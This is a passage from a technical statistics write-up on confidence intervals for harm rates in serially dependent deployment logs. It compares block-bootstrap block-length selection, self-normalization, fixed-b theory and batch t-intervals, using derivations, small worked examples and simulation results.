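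A count of harms can take only whole-number values, and one of the conditions listed in *Bootstrap Methods* excludes such sums. These conditions come from work by Götze and Hipp, which Götze and Künsch extended, on when the correction to the normal approximation is valid for a sum. In the Markov chain example, the number of harmful records has a standard deviation of about 20, so the most likely count has a probability of about 2%. The cumulative distribution therefore rises in steps of up to 0.02, and a smooth curve can't approximate it with an error much below 0.01, which is already the size of $n^{-1/2}$ at $n=10{,}000$. Studentizing may still help in practice, but under these conditions the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for a harm indicator.

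Even where the theory applies, the improvement can be hard to see. Romano and Wolf quote the econometrician Joel Horowitz, who wrote in 2001 that the block bootstrap's performance in simulations "has been disappointing". They attribute much of this reputation to researchers neglecting the block length. Bühlmann adds that there is no easy way to judge from the data whether a second-order method is worth using.

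### Choosing the block length

Short blocks break up too much of the dependence. Long blocks preserve it, but the log then contains few separate blocks, and the estimate depends heavily on what happened to be in them. For the moving and circular versions, Politis and White give these large-sample approximations, which they take from Lahiri:

$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac{G}{b},\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{4}{3}\,\sigma^4\,\frac{b}{n},\qquad\text{with } G=2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,\gamma(k).$$

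If harms cluster, $G$ is positive and the bootstrap underestimates the variance on average, though by less than the formula for independent records does.

*Bootstrap Methods* shows the trade-off in a simulation with 125 observations and a true scaled variance of 3.98. Resampling single observations gave an average estimate of 1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Blocks of three had the smallest mean squared error, although their average estimate was only 3.20. Blocks of 10 raised the average to 3.47 but also raised the standard deviation to 1.7.

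The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and it is smallest at

$$b=\left(\frac{3G^2}{2\sigma^4}\right)^{1/3}n^{1/3}.$$

At that length it shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. The typical error of the variance estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Bühlmann points out that this rate doesn't improve when the dependence fades quickly. Even if the autocovariances decay exponentially, as they do in the Markov chain, the triangular window still shrinks the ones at short lags.

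For the Markov chain, $G$ is 7.5 times $\gamma(0)$, and the best block length is about $1.74\,n^{1/3}$, which is 37 records for a log of 10,000 records and 174 for a log of a million. With blocks of 37 records in the smaller log, the formulas give a bias of $-0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.28 for the estimate of a factor whose true value is 4.

The bias is about right, but the standard deviation is far too optimistic. The variance formula keeps only the part of the noise that grows with the block length. Another part depends mainly on how many bursts the log contains, and theory can ignore it because it eventually becomes small by comparison. With only about 40 bursts, it dominates. Each burst adds roughly the square of its length to the estimate, so a few long ones can change the result a lot. A rough calculation for this invented chain, which treats the bursts as independent of one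 another, gives:

| Block length | Average factor recovered (true value 4) | Coverage if the estimate had no noise | Standard deviation of the factor, 10,000 records | Standard deviation of the factor, 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 92% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 3.85 | 94.6% | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 3.96 | 94.9% | 1.5 | 0.15 |

In the smaller log, block lengths of 10 and 50 give the variance estimate about the same total error, because the noise is much larger than the bias at both lengths. In the larger log, blocks of 10 are clearly too short, because the estimate has so little noise that its bias of 0.75 is by far the larger source of error.

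The best block length also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Hall, Horowitz and Jing (1995), in *On Blocking Rules for the Bootstrap with Dependent Data*, showed that the best length grows like $n^{1/3}$ for a variance, $n^{1/4}$ for a one-sided distribution function and $n^{1/5}$ for a two-sided one. For a million records these powers are 100, about 32 and about 16, before multiplying by constants that depend on the process. A length that suits the standard error may therefore be too long for the percentiles of a studentized statistic.

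Hall and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the block length from the data. Nordman and Lahiri (2014), in *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap*, describe the version for a variance. The analyst first makes a provisional variance estimate from the whole log with a trial block length. The analyst then takes all the overlapping stretches of some shorter length $m$, runs the block bootstrap on each with a range of block lengths, and records how far each result is from the provisional estimate. The block length with the smallest average squared error is the best one for a log of $m$ records, and multiplying it by $(n/m)^{1/3}$ scales it up to the full log.

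This method works for many kinds of statistic, but it replaces one tuning choice with two, the trial length and $m$. The analyst can repeat the procedure using the selected length as the new trial length, though *Bootstrap Methods* warns that the repetitions may never converge.

The method of Politis and White estimates the unknown quantities in the formula for the best block length. The analyst plots the sample autocorrelations and finds the lag $\hat m$ after which they are all negligible. The analyst then estimates both $G$ and $\sigma^2$ with weighted sums of autocovariances up to lag $2\hat m$, giving full weight up to $\hat m$ and declining weight after that. In the Markov chain example, the true correlation is 0.028 at lag 7 and 0.017 at lag 8. If "negligible" means below 0.02, which is two standard errors for 10,000 independent records, $\hat m$ would be about 7. Nordman and Lahiri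 found that, for variance estimation, the relative error of this selector can shrink like $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/6}$ for the method of Hall and colleagues. Stashevsky's R package *blocklength* includes both selectors, with the 2009 correction.

The Politis–White selector is circular because it estimates the long-run variance $\sigma^2$, with a bandwidth of its own, to choose the block length for a bootstrap that estimates $\sigma^2$ again. The basic bootstrap with this selector therefore involves two estimates of $\sigma^2$, and a studentized interval adds a third for the real log.

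Even a well-chosen block length leaves the variance estimate biased downward. Patton and colleagues simulated series in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus normal noise, so the true long-run variance was 11.1. For the circular bootstrap, the selected block lengths averaged 90% of the theoretical optimum with 200 observations and 95% with 800, but the variance estimates averaged only 8.2 and 9.5. If every estimate had equalled its average, nominal 95% intervals would have had about 91% and 93% coverage. The optimal length minimises the estimate's mean squared error, which means allowing some bias to reduce noise.

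An analyst who cares mainly about coverage can instead choose the block length by simulating logs from a fitted model and checking how often the interval from each length contains the true rate. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) ran this kind of check on a block wild bootstrap, a related method that multiplies blocks of residuals by random weights instead of moving them around. With blocks of 15 months or more, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it 5.6% to 6.2% of the time, and making the blocks longer hardly changed this.

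## What does self-normalization put in place of the variance estimate?

Self-normalization divides the squared estimation error by a normalizer computed from the running harm rate. The long-run variance $\sigma^2$ cancels, so the analyst has no block length to choose.

For a harm rate, the normalizer is exactly half the triangular-window estimate of the long-run variance from the block bootstrap, with the bandwidth set to the full length of the log. Statisticians often describe self-normalization as avoiding variance estimation, which is only partly true here. The analyst still computes a variance estimate, but doesn't have to choose its bandwidth or rely on its accuracy.

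### From regression tests to confidence intervals

The idea comes from econometrics. Kiefer, Vogelsang and Bunzel (2000), in *Simple Robust Testing of Regression Hypotheses*, wanted to test regression coefficients when the errors are serially correlated in an unknown way. They applied a random transformation, computed from the data, to the coefficient estimates so that the large-sample distribution of the test statistic doesn't depend on the unknown correlation. Estimating a harm rate is the simplest case of their problem, a regression with only an intercept.

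*Testing That a Dependent Process Is Uncorrelated* (Lobato, 2001) used a similar device to test for zero correlation in series that may still be dependent in other ways. The test doesn't require the user to choose an arbitrary number. Shao then extended the approach to confidence intervals for a wide class of statistics, replacing the cumulative sums in Lobato's normalizer with recursive estimates, which are the statistic recomputed on the first record, the first two, the first three and so on. For a mean, the two normalizers are the same.

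They differ for a statistic such as the median, where self-normalization also saves the most work. The long-run variance of a sample median depends on the density of the data at the median, and estimating that density requires a second smoothing parameter in addition to the bandwidth. A harm rate requires no density estimate, so self-normalization only removes the need to choose a bandwidth.

The term "self-normalized" is also used for other methods, which don't correct for serial dependence. In work on independent data, a self-normalized sum is usually scaled by its own sample variance, as in Student's t-statistic. For a harm indicator, this gives the usual interval. In importance sampling, a self-normalized estimate is divided by the sum of its weights, as in Pinterest's prevalence estimate.

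### How the long-run variance cancels

Let $\hat p_t$ be the harm rate in the first $t$ records, so that $\hat p_n=\hat p$ is the rate in the whole log. The normalizer is

$$W=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}t^2(\hat p_t-\hat p)^2 .$$

The factor $t^2$ prevents the first few records from dominating. After one record the running rate is either 0 or 1, which is a long way from $\hat p$ but means very little. Multiplying by $t$ turns the difference between two rates into a count:

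$$D_t=t(\hat p_t-\hat p)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}X_s-t\hat p .$$

$D_t$ is the number of harms in the first $t$ records minus the number expected if harms were spread evenly through the log. It is always zero at the last record. $W$ is the sum of the $D_t^2$ divided by $n^2$, so it is large when the running harm count is far above or below an even pace for much of the log.

The cancellation takes four steps.

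1. Rewrite $D_t$ in terms of the unknown process rate $p$. Subtracting $p$ from every record changes nothing, because it drops out of the difference:

$$D_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(X_s-p)-\frac{t}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}(X_s-p).$$

2. Apply the functional central limit theorem. In a long log, the running total of $X_s-p$, divided by $\sqrt n$, behaves like $\sigma B(r)$, where $B$ is standard Brownian motion and $r=t/n$ is the fraction of the log read so far. So $D_t/\sqrt n$ behaves like $\sigma\{B(r)-rB(1)\}$. Probabilists call the path in braces a Brownian bridge, because it starts and ends at zero.

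3. Square and average. $W$ is the average of $(D_t/\sqrt n)^2$ over the log, so it behaves like $\sigma^2V$, where

$$V=\int_0^1\{B(r)-rB(1)\}^2\,dr .$$

4. Divide. The error at the end of the log, $\sqrt n(\hat p-p)$, behaves like $\sigma B(1)$, and therefore

$$\frac{n(\hat p-p)^2}{W}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2B(1)^2}{\sigma^2V}=\frac{B(1)^2}{V}.$$

The last expression contains no unknown quantities, so it has the same distribution for a log with long bursts of harm as for one with independent records. Steps 3 and 4 have to hold jointly, and they do because the numerator and denominator come from the same path.

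### The critical value and the interval

To get an interval, the analyst needs the value that $B(1)^2/V$ exceeds 5% of the time. Lobato tabulated such values by simulation, and the usual figure for 95% is 45.4. The interval is then

$$\hat p\pm\sqrt{\frac{45.4\,W}{n}} .$$

Numerical integration confirms the value. The end point $B(1)$ is independent of the bridge, and $V$ has a classical distribution (the large-sample distribution of the Cramér–von Mises goodness-of-fit statistic). The probability of exceeding $c$ therefore reduces to a single integral:

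$$P\!\left(\frac{B(1)^2}{V}>c\right)=\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\sqrt{\frac{x}{\sinh x}}\;d\theta,\qquad x=\frac{\sqrt c}{\cos\theta}.$$

At $c=45.4$ it equals 5.02%, and it reaches 5% at about 45.5. The difference is too small to matter.

The critical value of 45.4 is much larger than 3.84, the square of 1.96, which would apply if the denominator were $\sigma^2$ itself. Much of the difference is due to scale, because $V$ averages 1/6 and $W$ is therefore typically much smaller than $\sigma^2$. Dividing 45.4 by 6 to adjust for this gives 7.6. The remaining difference between 7.6 and 3.84 compensates for the randomness of $W$.

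The same critical value works for every log. *Diagnostic Checking in Multivariate ARMA Models With Dependent Errors* (2024) compares this to looking up a chi-squared table, since neither requires computing critical values from the data. A bootstrap has to simulate a new critical value for each log. A block bootstrap can also be used to find the critical value for $n(\hat p-p)^2/W$, but this requires choosing a block length, which self-normalization alone avoids.

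The method extends to several harm categories at once. $W$ becomes a matrix, and the interval becomes a region that should contain all the true rates simultaneously with 95% probability. Lobato's table covers up to 20 dimensions, the number of categories that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT conversations. A region for all 20 may be inaccurate, though, because the large-sample approximation tends to get worse as the number of parameters grows, as Shao notes.

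### A log of twelve records

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a tiny invented log:

0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0

It has three harms, so $\hat p=0.25$, and an even pace would be a quarter of a harm per record. After four records the log has two harms where an even pace would give one, so $D_4=1$. The full sequence of $D_t$ is −0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The squares add up to 3.125, so

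$$W=\frac{3.125}{144}=0.0217,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{45.4\times0.0217}{12}}=0.287 .$$

The interval runs from −0.04 to 0.54. A harm rate can't be negative, so the analyst can cut the interval off at zero without affecting its coverage. Twelve records are far too few for the Brownian approximation, so analysts shouldn't use an interval like this in practice.

The calculation needs only one pass through the log. Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, give an updating formula that, for a harm rate, uses the current rate and two running sums. If $S_t$ is the number of harms in the first $t$ records, the formula is

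$$n^2W=\sum_t S_t^2-2\hat p\sum_t tS_t+\hat p^2\,\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}.$$

For the twelve records this is $57-94.5+40.625=3.125$, as before.

Moving the three harms around shows how the normalizer responds to their order:

| Positions of the three harms | $W$ | Half-width of the self-normalized interval | Half-width of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10 | 0.0078 | 0.17 | 0.245 |
| 3, 4, 9 | 0.0217 | 0.29 | 0.245 |
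| 6, 7, 8 | 0.0391 | 0.38 | 0.245 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1432 | 0.74 | 0.245 |

Evenly spaced harms give a narrow interval and bunched harms give a wide one, as they should. The logs in the last two rows each contain a single burst of three harms, but the interval is almost twice as wide when the burst comes at the start. In a stationary process, the position of a burst is due to chance and has no bearing on the long-run variance. $W$ depends on it because an early burst puts the running count ahead of an even pace for the rest of the log, while a burst in the middle only moves the count from somewhat behind that pace to somewhat ahead. For one short burst in a long log, $W$ is four times as large when the burst is at either end as when it is in the middle, so $W$ is a very noisy guide to $\sigma^2$.

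### The variance estimate inside the normalizer

Kutta and Shao write that the normalizer does not estimate $\sigma$. Pan (2021), in *On the use of inconsistent normalizers for statistical inference on dependent data*, describes self-normalization as studentizing with an inconsistent variance estimator, meaning one that does not get arbitrarily close to the true value as the log gets longer. The two descriptions agree about what $W$ does and differ only over whether such a quantity should count as an estimate.

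The algebra favours Pan's description. The block bootstrap with block length $b$ approximately computes the Bartlett estimate, with its weights $1-k/b$. Shao credits Kiefer and Vogelsang with showing that setting $b=n$ gives exactly $2W$:

$$2W=\hat\gamma(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\hat\gamma(k).$$

To see why, write $e_t=X_t-\hat p$. Each $D_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ of these deviations, and the product $e_ie_j$ appears in $D_t^2$ whenever $t$ is at least as large as both $i$ and $j$. That happens for $n+1-\max(i,j)$ values of $t$, so

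$$\sum_tD_t^2=\sum_i\sum_j\{n+1-\max(i,j)\}\,e_ie_j .$$

The deviations sum to zero, so any part of the bracket that is constant, or depends on only one of $i$ and $j$, contributes nothing. Since $\max(i,j)=\frac12(i+j+|i-j|)$, only $-\frac12\sum_i\sum_j|i-j|\,e_ie_j$ remains. The Bartlett sum simplifies in the same way to $-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j|i-j|\,e_ie_j$, which is $2W$. In the twelve-record log, the double sum is −6.25, so the Bartlett sum is $6.25/144=0.0434$, twice the $W$ of 0.0217.

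So the analyst does compute a variance-like quantity from the same autocovariances as the block bootstrap. It is a sum over every lag, which would be zero if the lags were weighted equally, but the triangular weights prevent this.

A block bootstrap can't reproduce this case by using a single block as long as the log. With $b=n$ there is only one block to draw, so every artificial log is a copy of the real one and the harm rates don't vary. The moving block bootstrap matches the Bartlett formula only if we ignore effects at the ends of the log, and those effects dominate when the block is this long.

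$2W$ is a very poor estimate of $\sigma^2$. Its large-sample average is only $\sigma^2/3$, because measuring the deviations from $\hat p$ instead of $p$ removes much of the variation. It also stays noisy however long the log gets, because the autocovariances at long lags come from few pairs of records (the longest uses only the first and the last), and a longer log adds more such lags. In 95% of long logs, $V$ lies between about 0.03 and 0.58. For the Markov chain used in earlier examples, with a true $\sigma^2$ of 0.0396, this puts $2W$ between 0.0024 and 0.046. The error in a block bootstrap's variance estimate does shrink as the log grows, although slowly.

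### Correct coverage from an inaccurate estimate

An interval can be valid with a rough variance estimate if its critical value allows for the roughness, as in Student's t-interval. Suppose an analyst cuts a long log into four equal stretches and computes the harm rate in each. Under weak dependence the four rates are nearly independent and nearly normal, so a t-interval with three degrees of freedom is valid. Its critical value is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because the variance is estimated from only four numbers, and that estimate stays rough even if each stretch contains a million records.

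Self-normalization does the same with a different rough estimate. Once $\sigma^2$ has cancelled, the noise in $W$ has a known distribution that doesn't vary with the kind of dependence in the log, which is why a single table of critical values can work.

The normal critical value would fail badly here. An analyst who treated $2W$ as the long-run variance and used 1.96 would get an interval with about 67% coverage in large samples. Removing the bias isn't enough. If the analyst used $6W$, which has the right average, coverage would rise only to about 87%, and collecting more data would not improve it. (Both figures come from the integral above, with $c=7.68$ and $c=23.05$.)

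Self-normalization is one case of a general econometric theory called fixed-$b$ theory. Let $b$ now stand for the bandwidth as a fraction of the log's length. Classical theory assumes that $b$ shrinks towards zero as the log grows, so that the variance estimate converges and the normal critical value applies. Fixed-$b$ theory holds $b$ constant, so the variance estimate converges to $\sigma^2$ times a random variable whose distribution depends only on $b$ and the shape of the window. The analyst looks up the critical value for that $b$ and window. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2002), in *Heteroskedasticity-Autocorrelation Robust Testing Using Bandwidth Equal to Sample Size*, worked out the extreme case, $b=1$, and showed that valid tests are possible even though the variance estimators are inconsistent.

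For a bandwidth of 50 in a log of 10,000 records, $b$ is 0.005 and the fixed-$b$ critical value is very close to 1.96. At $b=1$ with the triangular window, the variance estimate is $2W$, so the critical value is $\sqrt{45.4/2} \approx 4.8$. An analyst could also choose a $b$ between these two values.

This weakens the claim that self-normalization has no tuning parameter, since it has a bandwidth, which the method fixes at $n$ for every log. Fixing the bandwidth still has a practical benefit, because two analysts with the same log get the same interval, and neither can try several bandwidths and report the most convenient result. Shao defends this choice, $b=1$, because it distorted test sizes least in Kiefer and Vogelsang's later work, though the resulting intervals tend to be wider.

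### What the cancellation requires

Shao's derivation uses the functional central limit theorem with a single positive $\sigma$ for the whole log. It also requires a condition on the remainder left when a complicated statistic is approximated by an average. A harm rate is already an average, so the remainder is zero and the condition holds.

The assumption of a single $\sigma$ is more likely to fail. *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (Heinrichs, 2025) considers series that drift gradually. The running total then approaches $\int_0^t\sigma(x)\,dB_x$, in which each stretch of the log has its own scale. The numerator and the normalizer combine these scales differently, so no common factor cancels.

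Strict stationarity isn't always necessary, however. *Self-Normalized Inference in (Quantile, Expected Shortfall) Regressions for Time Series* (Hoga and Schulz, 2025) allows the distribution to vary from one observation to the next, provided that the relevant averages converge as the sample grows. This might cover a deployment log in which harms cluster more by day than by night, if the log spans many days and the average harm rate stays the same. A lasting change in clustering halfway through the log would violate the condition.

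If correlations fade so slowly that $\sigma^2$ is infinite, the running total no longer behaves like Brownian motion. The scale typically still cancels, but the ratio's limiting distribution now depends on how persistent the series is. The analyst would need to know the degree of persistence to find the right critical value, and 45.4 would be too small. Shao's 2015 review of self-normalization covers long-memory and locally stationary series, but they need their own versions of the method.

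### Other possible normalizers

Shao calls his choice of the average squared height of the bridge "somewhat arbitrary" and writes that other smooth functions of the same path would also work, each with its own simulated critical values. The scale cancels only if doubling the path doubles the normalizer (or quadruples it, if the numerator is a squared error). For example, the distance between the path's highest and lowest points doubles when the path is doubled.

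Hoga and Schulz leave the first part of the sample out of their sum because a regression estimated from a few observations can be very unstable. Other normalizers add backward estimates, which use only the last records. For a harm rate, the backward version gives the same $W$, since any surplus of harms in the first $t$ records, relative to the overall rate, is matched by an equal deficit in the rest. For a median or a ratio, it can give a different $W$.

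Each normalizer gives a different interval for the same log, so the analyst has to choose one before seeing the results. The critical values are valid only for a normalizer chosen in advance, so they would be wrong if the analyst computed several intervals and reported the narrowest. Pan studies weights chosen from the data to make the interval as short as possible, but that procedure needs its own distribution theory.

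## Which method covers the true rate more often, and how much wider are its intervals?

In simulations, self-normalized intervals usually contain the true value more often than intervals based on a block-bootstrap variance, and the gap grows as the dependence gets stronger. They are also wider, averaging about 1.3 times the width of an interval that uses the true long-run variance. A third option is a t-interval computed from the harm rates in a few long stretches of the log. It needs only a standard t-table, and with about eight stretches it is narrower than the self-normalized interval.

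### Fifty observations and four methods

Shao simulated series in which each value is $\rho$ times the previous one plus normal noise, with $\rho$ equal to 0, 0.5 or 0.8. Each series had only 50 observations. For the mean, Shao generated 2,000 series per setting and computed nominal 95% intervals in four ways:

- the moving block bootstrap without studentizing
- the normal approximation, which is 1.96 block-bootstrap standard errors to each side
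- self-normalization with the tabulated critical value
- self-normalization with a critical value found by a block bootstrap.

The methods that use a bootstrap tried every block length from 1 to 15.

All four methods gave intervals that covered the true mean too rarely. The unstudentized bootstrap and the normal approximation had similar coverage and similar widths, as expected if the bootstrap mostly just estimates a standard error. Coverage for both fell quickly as the correlation rose. Self-normalized intervals were wider than either. When $\rho$ was 0.8, bootstrapping the self-normalized statistic gave better coverage than using the tabulated critical value at every block length, but the intervals were wider still.

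Shao published these coverages as plots, and a rough calculation can estimate their values. For the two methods that use a bootstrap variance, the calculation assumes every variance estimate equals its average, so the real coverage would be lower than calculated. For self-normalization, it assumes the normalizer has its large-sample distribution, scaled down to match its true average at 50 observations.

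| Correlation between neighbours | Bootstrap variance, blocks of 1 | Bootstrap variance, blocks of 10 | Self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 89% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 81% | 91% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the 50 observations carry about as much information as six independent ones. With blocks of 10, the bootstrap's variance estimate averages only 44% of the true variance, and no other block length does much better. The estimate is low partly because of the triangular weights and partly because deviations are measured around the sample mean instead of the true mean. On average, the normalizer $W$ is about 70% of its large-sample value. Its bandwidth is the whole series, so it hardly shrinks the covariances at short lags, and the critical value of 45.4 already accounts for the use of the sample mean.

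The results for 50 observations can apply even to a log with millions of records, because what matters is the log's length relative to how long the dependence lasts. If the daily harm rate has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, a 50-day log is much like Shao's hardest case, however many records each day contains.

Shao tabulated coverage for some other statistics, in longer series. One was the covariance between neighbouring observations, in six models with 150 or 600 observations. The competing method was a normal interval with a consistent variance estimate and an automatically chosen bandwidth:

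| Observations | Self-normalized, range over six models | Consistent variance estimate, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 78–92% | 68–86% |
| 600 | 87–93% | 79–90% |

Self-normalization had better coverage in every model at both lengths. Its advantage mostly disappeared for the correlation between neighbours, which is the covariance divided by the variance. There, both methods' coverage was usually within a few points of 95%, and in one model with 150 observations the consistent estimate covered the true value more often, 92.1% of the time compared with 90.2% for self-normalization.

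The median is the closest case to a harm indicator, because the error of a sample median depends on a series of zeros and ones that records whether each observation is below the true median. Self-normalized intervals covered the true median 92.4% to 93.5% of the time with 150 observations and 93.5% to 94.3% with 600. This is encouraging, but about half of observations fall below the median, while a harm might occur once in a thousand records.

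### Why a rougher estimate gives more accurate coverage

The trade-off is easiest to see if an analyst cuts the log into $q$ equal stretches, or batches, and estimates the variance from the $q$ batch means. Zhang and Shao (2013), in *Fixed-smoothing asymptotics for time series*, derived an expansion for the coverage of this kind of interval when the data are Gaussian. If the analyst uses the normal critical value, 1.96, and $q$ is fairly large, it becomes

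$$\text{coverage}\approx 0.95-\frac{0.28}{q-1}-0.115\,\frac{q\,G}{\sigma^2 n},\qquad G=2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,\gamma(k).$$

The term $0.28/(q-1)$ comes from estimating a variance from only $q$ numbers. The term with $G$ comes from dependence across the joins between batches, which makes the batch means vary too little relative to the error of the overall mean. More batches make the variance estimate less noisy but add more joins. Coverage error is smallest when $q$ grows like $\sqrt n$, and even then it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

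Using a critical value from the t-distribution removes the noise term, so the analyst no longer needs many batches. With $q$ fixed, the only large error left comes from the joins, and it shrinks like $1/n$.

Self-normalization has the same advantage, since the critical value 45.4 already allows for the noise in $W$. Shao cites Michael Jansson's 2004 result that the method's error is at most of order $\log(n)/n$ for Gaussian data. Sun, Phillips and Jin tightened this to $1/n$ in 2008. For the standard approach, which relies on a consistent variance estimate, Shao gives an error no better than $n^{-1/2}$.

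We can tell little from these rates about the size of the errors in a particular log. For 10,000 Gaussian observations with the same autocorrelations as the Markov chain from the earlier examples, $G/\sigma^2$ is 1.875. With the normal critical value, the best choice is about 113 batches, which gives 94.5% coverage. Eight batches with a t critical value give coverage within 0.02 percentage points of 95%. A difference of half a percentage point is too small to decide between the methods, so the theoretical advantage hardly matters in a long Gaussian series with short-lived dependence.

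Harm indicators are not Gaussian, though, and rare bursts make the variance estimate far noisier. In the 10,000-record harm log, blocks of 50 recover an average factor of 3.85 out of 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Averaging over that noise brings the coverage of the bootstrap interval down from 94.6% to about 93%. (This assumes that errors in the variance estimate are unrelated to errors in the harm rate, which is optimistic, since a log that happens to contain few harms tends to give both a low rate and a narrow interval.)

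The $1/n$ result for self-normalization may not hold without the Gaussian assumption either. Zhang and Shao conjecture that the leading error in the batch t-statistic's one-sided probabilities is then of order $1/\sqrt n$. Two-sided intervals should be more accurate than that, because the main effect of skewness adds misses in one tail and removes them in the other. But harm counts are whole numbers, which smooth expansions of this kind don't cover.

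### The price in width

The half-width of a self-normalized interval is $\sqrt{45.4\,W/n}$, and in a long log $W$ averages $\sigma^2/6$. The root-mean-square half-width is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{45.4}{6}}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=2.75\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

An analyst who knew $\sigma$ would use a half-width of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The root-mean-square width of the self-normalized interval is 1.40 times this ideal, but a root mean square gives extra weight to the widest intervals. The mean width, computed by numerical integration, is 1.30 times the ideal, and the median is 1.19 times. The analyst would need about 70% more records to bring the mean width down to the ideal for the original sample size.

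The width also varies a lot between logs. In 95% of long logs it is between 0.6 and 2.6 times the ideal, and in about a third it is below the ideal. An interval 0.6 times as wide as the ideal contains the process rate only 76% of the time, while the widest intervals almost always contain it. The 95% coverage is an average over all these widths, and without knowing $\sigma$ the analyst can't tell whether a given log's interval is narrower or wider than the ideal.

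Econometricians describe this trade-off as "better size but less power". A test's size is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. A 95% interval contains exactly the values that a 5% test would not reject, so accurate size means accurate coverage, and less power means the interval contains more wrong values.

Shao measured how much power self-normalization loses in a test for zero correlation between neighbouring observations. With 100 observations and the tests adjusted to have the same false-positive rate, the self-normalized test detected a true correlation of 0.3 in 51% of cases, compared with 68% for a test using a consistent variance estimate. For harm rates, lower power means a greater chance of failing to notice that a new model is somewhat worse than the old one.

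### Bootstrapping the self-normalized statistic

An analyst can replace 45.4 with a critical value simulated from the log. For each artificial log, the analyst computes the ratio $n(\hat p^*-\hat p)^2/W^*$, where the harm rate $\hat p^*$ and the normalizer $W^*$ use the same formulas as for the real log. The 95th percentile of these ratios becomes the critical value. This helps mainly when the log is short, because $W$ then tends to be too small. If the blocks preserve enough of the dependence, $W^*$ is too small in a similar way, and the simulated critical value rises to compensate.

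The block length matters less here than in the ordinary block bootstrap. *Block Bootstrap HAC Robust Tests* (Gonçalves and Vogelsang, 2011) proves that bootstrapping a statistic of this kind gives the correct fixed-$b$ distribution in large samples, even if the bootstrap resamples single observations. The scale cancels in the artificial logs too, so an error in their variance does not affect the result in large samples, as it would in an ordinary bootstrap of single records.

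In short series, Shao writes, the size of the improvement still "critically depends on the choice of block size". Shao recommends the bootstrapped version to users who can choose the block length well and have enough computing power, and the tabulated value to everyone else. In 2010, proving that the block bootstrap improves the error rate of the self-normalized interval was still an open problem.

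*Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap* (Shao and Politis, 2012) also repairs the ordinary block bootstrap, starting from its p-value. For a proposed harm rate, the p-value is the share of simulated errors at least as large as the error that rate would imply. If the proposed rate is true, the p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it isn't when each block is a fixed fraction of the log. Its actual distribution then depends on that fraction but not on $\sigma$, which cancels, so the analyst can simulate the distribution once from Brownian motion and use its 2.5% and 97.5% points instead of the usual percentiles. In the paper's simulations, this improved coverage in most situations and made the intervals slightly wider.

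Studentizing with a consistent variance estimate seems to help less for a mean. In 2008, *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* compared five block-bootstrap bounds, three of them studentized, on series of 500 and 1,000 observations. All five performed similarly for the mean, though the refinements helped for a variance.

### Intervals from a few long batches

The batch t-interval is the simplest of these methods. If the harm rates in the $q$ batches have standard deviation $s$, the interval is $\hat p\pm t\,s/\sqrt q$, where $t$ is the critical value with $q-1$ degrees of freedom.

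Suppose the four quarters of a 10,000-record log have harm rates of 1.5%, 0.7%, 1.1% and 0.7%. Their mean is 1.0% and their standard deviation is 0.38 percentage points. With the critical value of 3.18, the interval is 0.39% to 1.61%.

Simulation researchers, who have long used batch means, found a way to cancel $\sigma$ before econometricians did. Su, Pasupathy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlapping Batch Confidence Intervals on Statistical Functionals Constructed from Time Series*, trace the idea to early work on "standardized time series", which Lee Schruben introduced in 1983. Their version uses large overlapping batches with special critical values. In their experiments, it often gave much better intervals than the bootstrap or subsampling (which estimates its critical values from short stretches of the data). They say the reasons are not yet fully understood.

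In *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, Ibragimov and Müller (2010) argued for the ordinary t-interval with a small, fixed number of batches. Its large-sample widths can be compared directly with those of self-normalization. The last column uses the Markov chain with a 1% harm rate and 10,000 records.

| Method | Root-mean-square width ÷ ideal | Average width ÷ ideal | Average half-width in the example (percentage points) |
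|---|---|---|---|
| Known long-run variance | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| t-interval, 16 batches | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| t-interval, 8 batches | 1.21 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| Self-normalization | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| t-interval, 4 batches | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| t-interval, 2 batches | 6.48 | 5.17 | 2.02 |

A self-normalized interval is about as wide as a t-interval from five batches. Increasing the number of batches from two to eight improves precision greatly, but going beyond sixteen improves it very little. Ibragimov and Müller calculate that, compared with a test that uses the true variance, the largest loss of power is 32 percentage points with four batches, 13 with eight and 5.8 with sixteen.

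They also ran a simulation that included both methods. It estimated a regression coefficient from 128 observations, with serially correlated regressors and errors. Subtracting their rejection rates from 100% gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals:

| Correlation | 4 batches | 8 batches | 16 batches | Self-normalized | Consistent estimate, automatic bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
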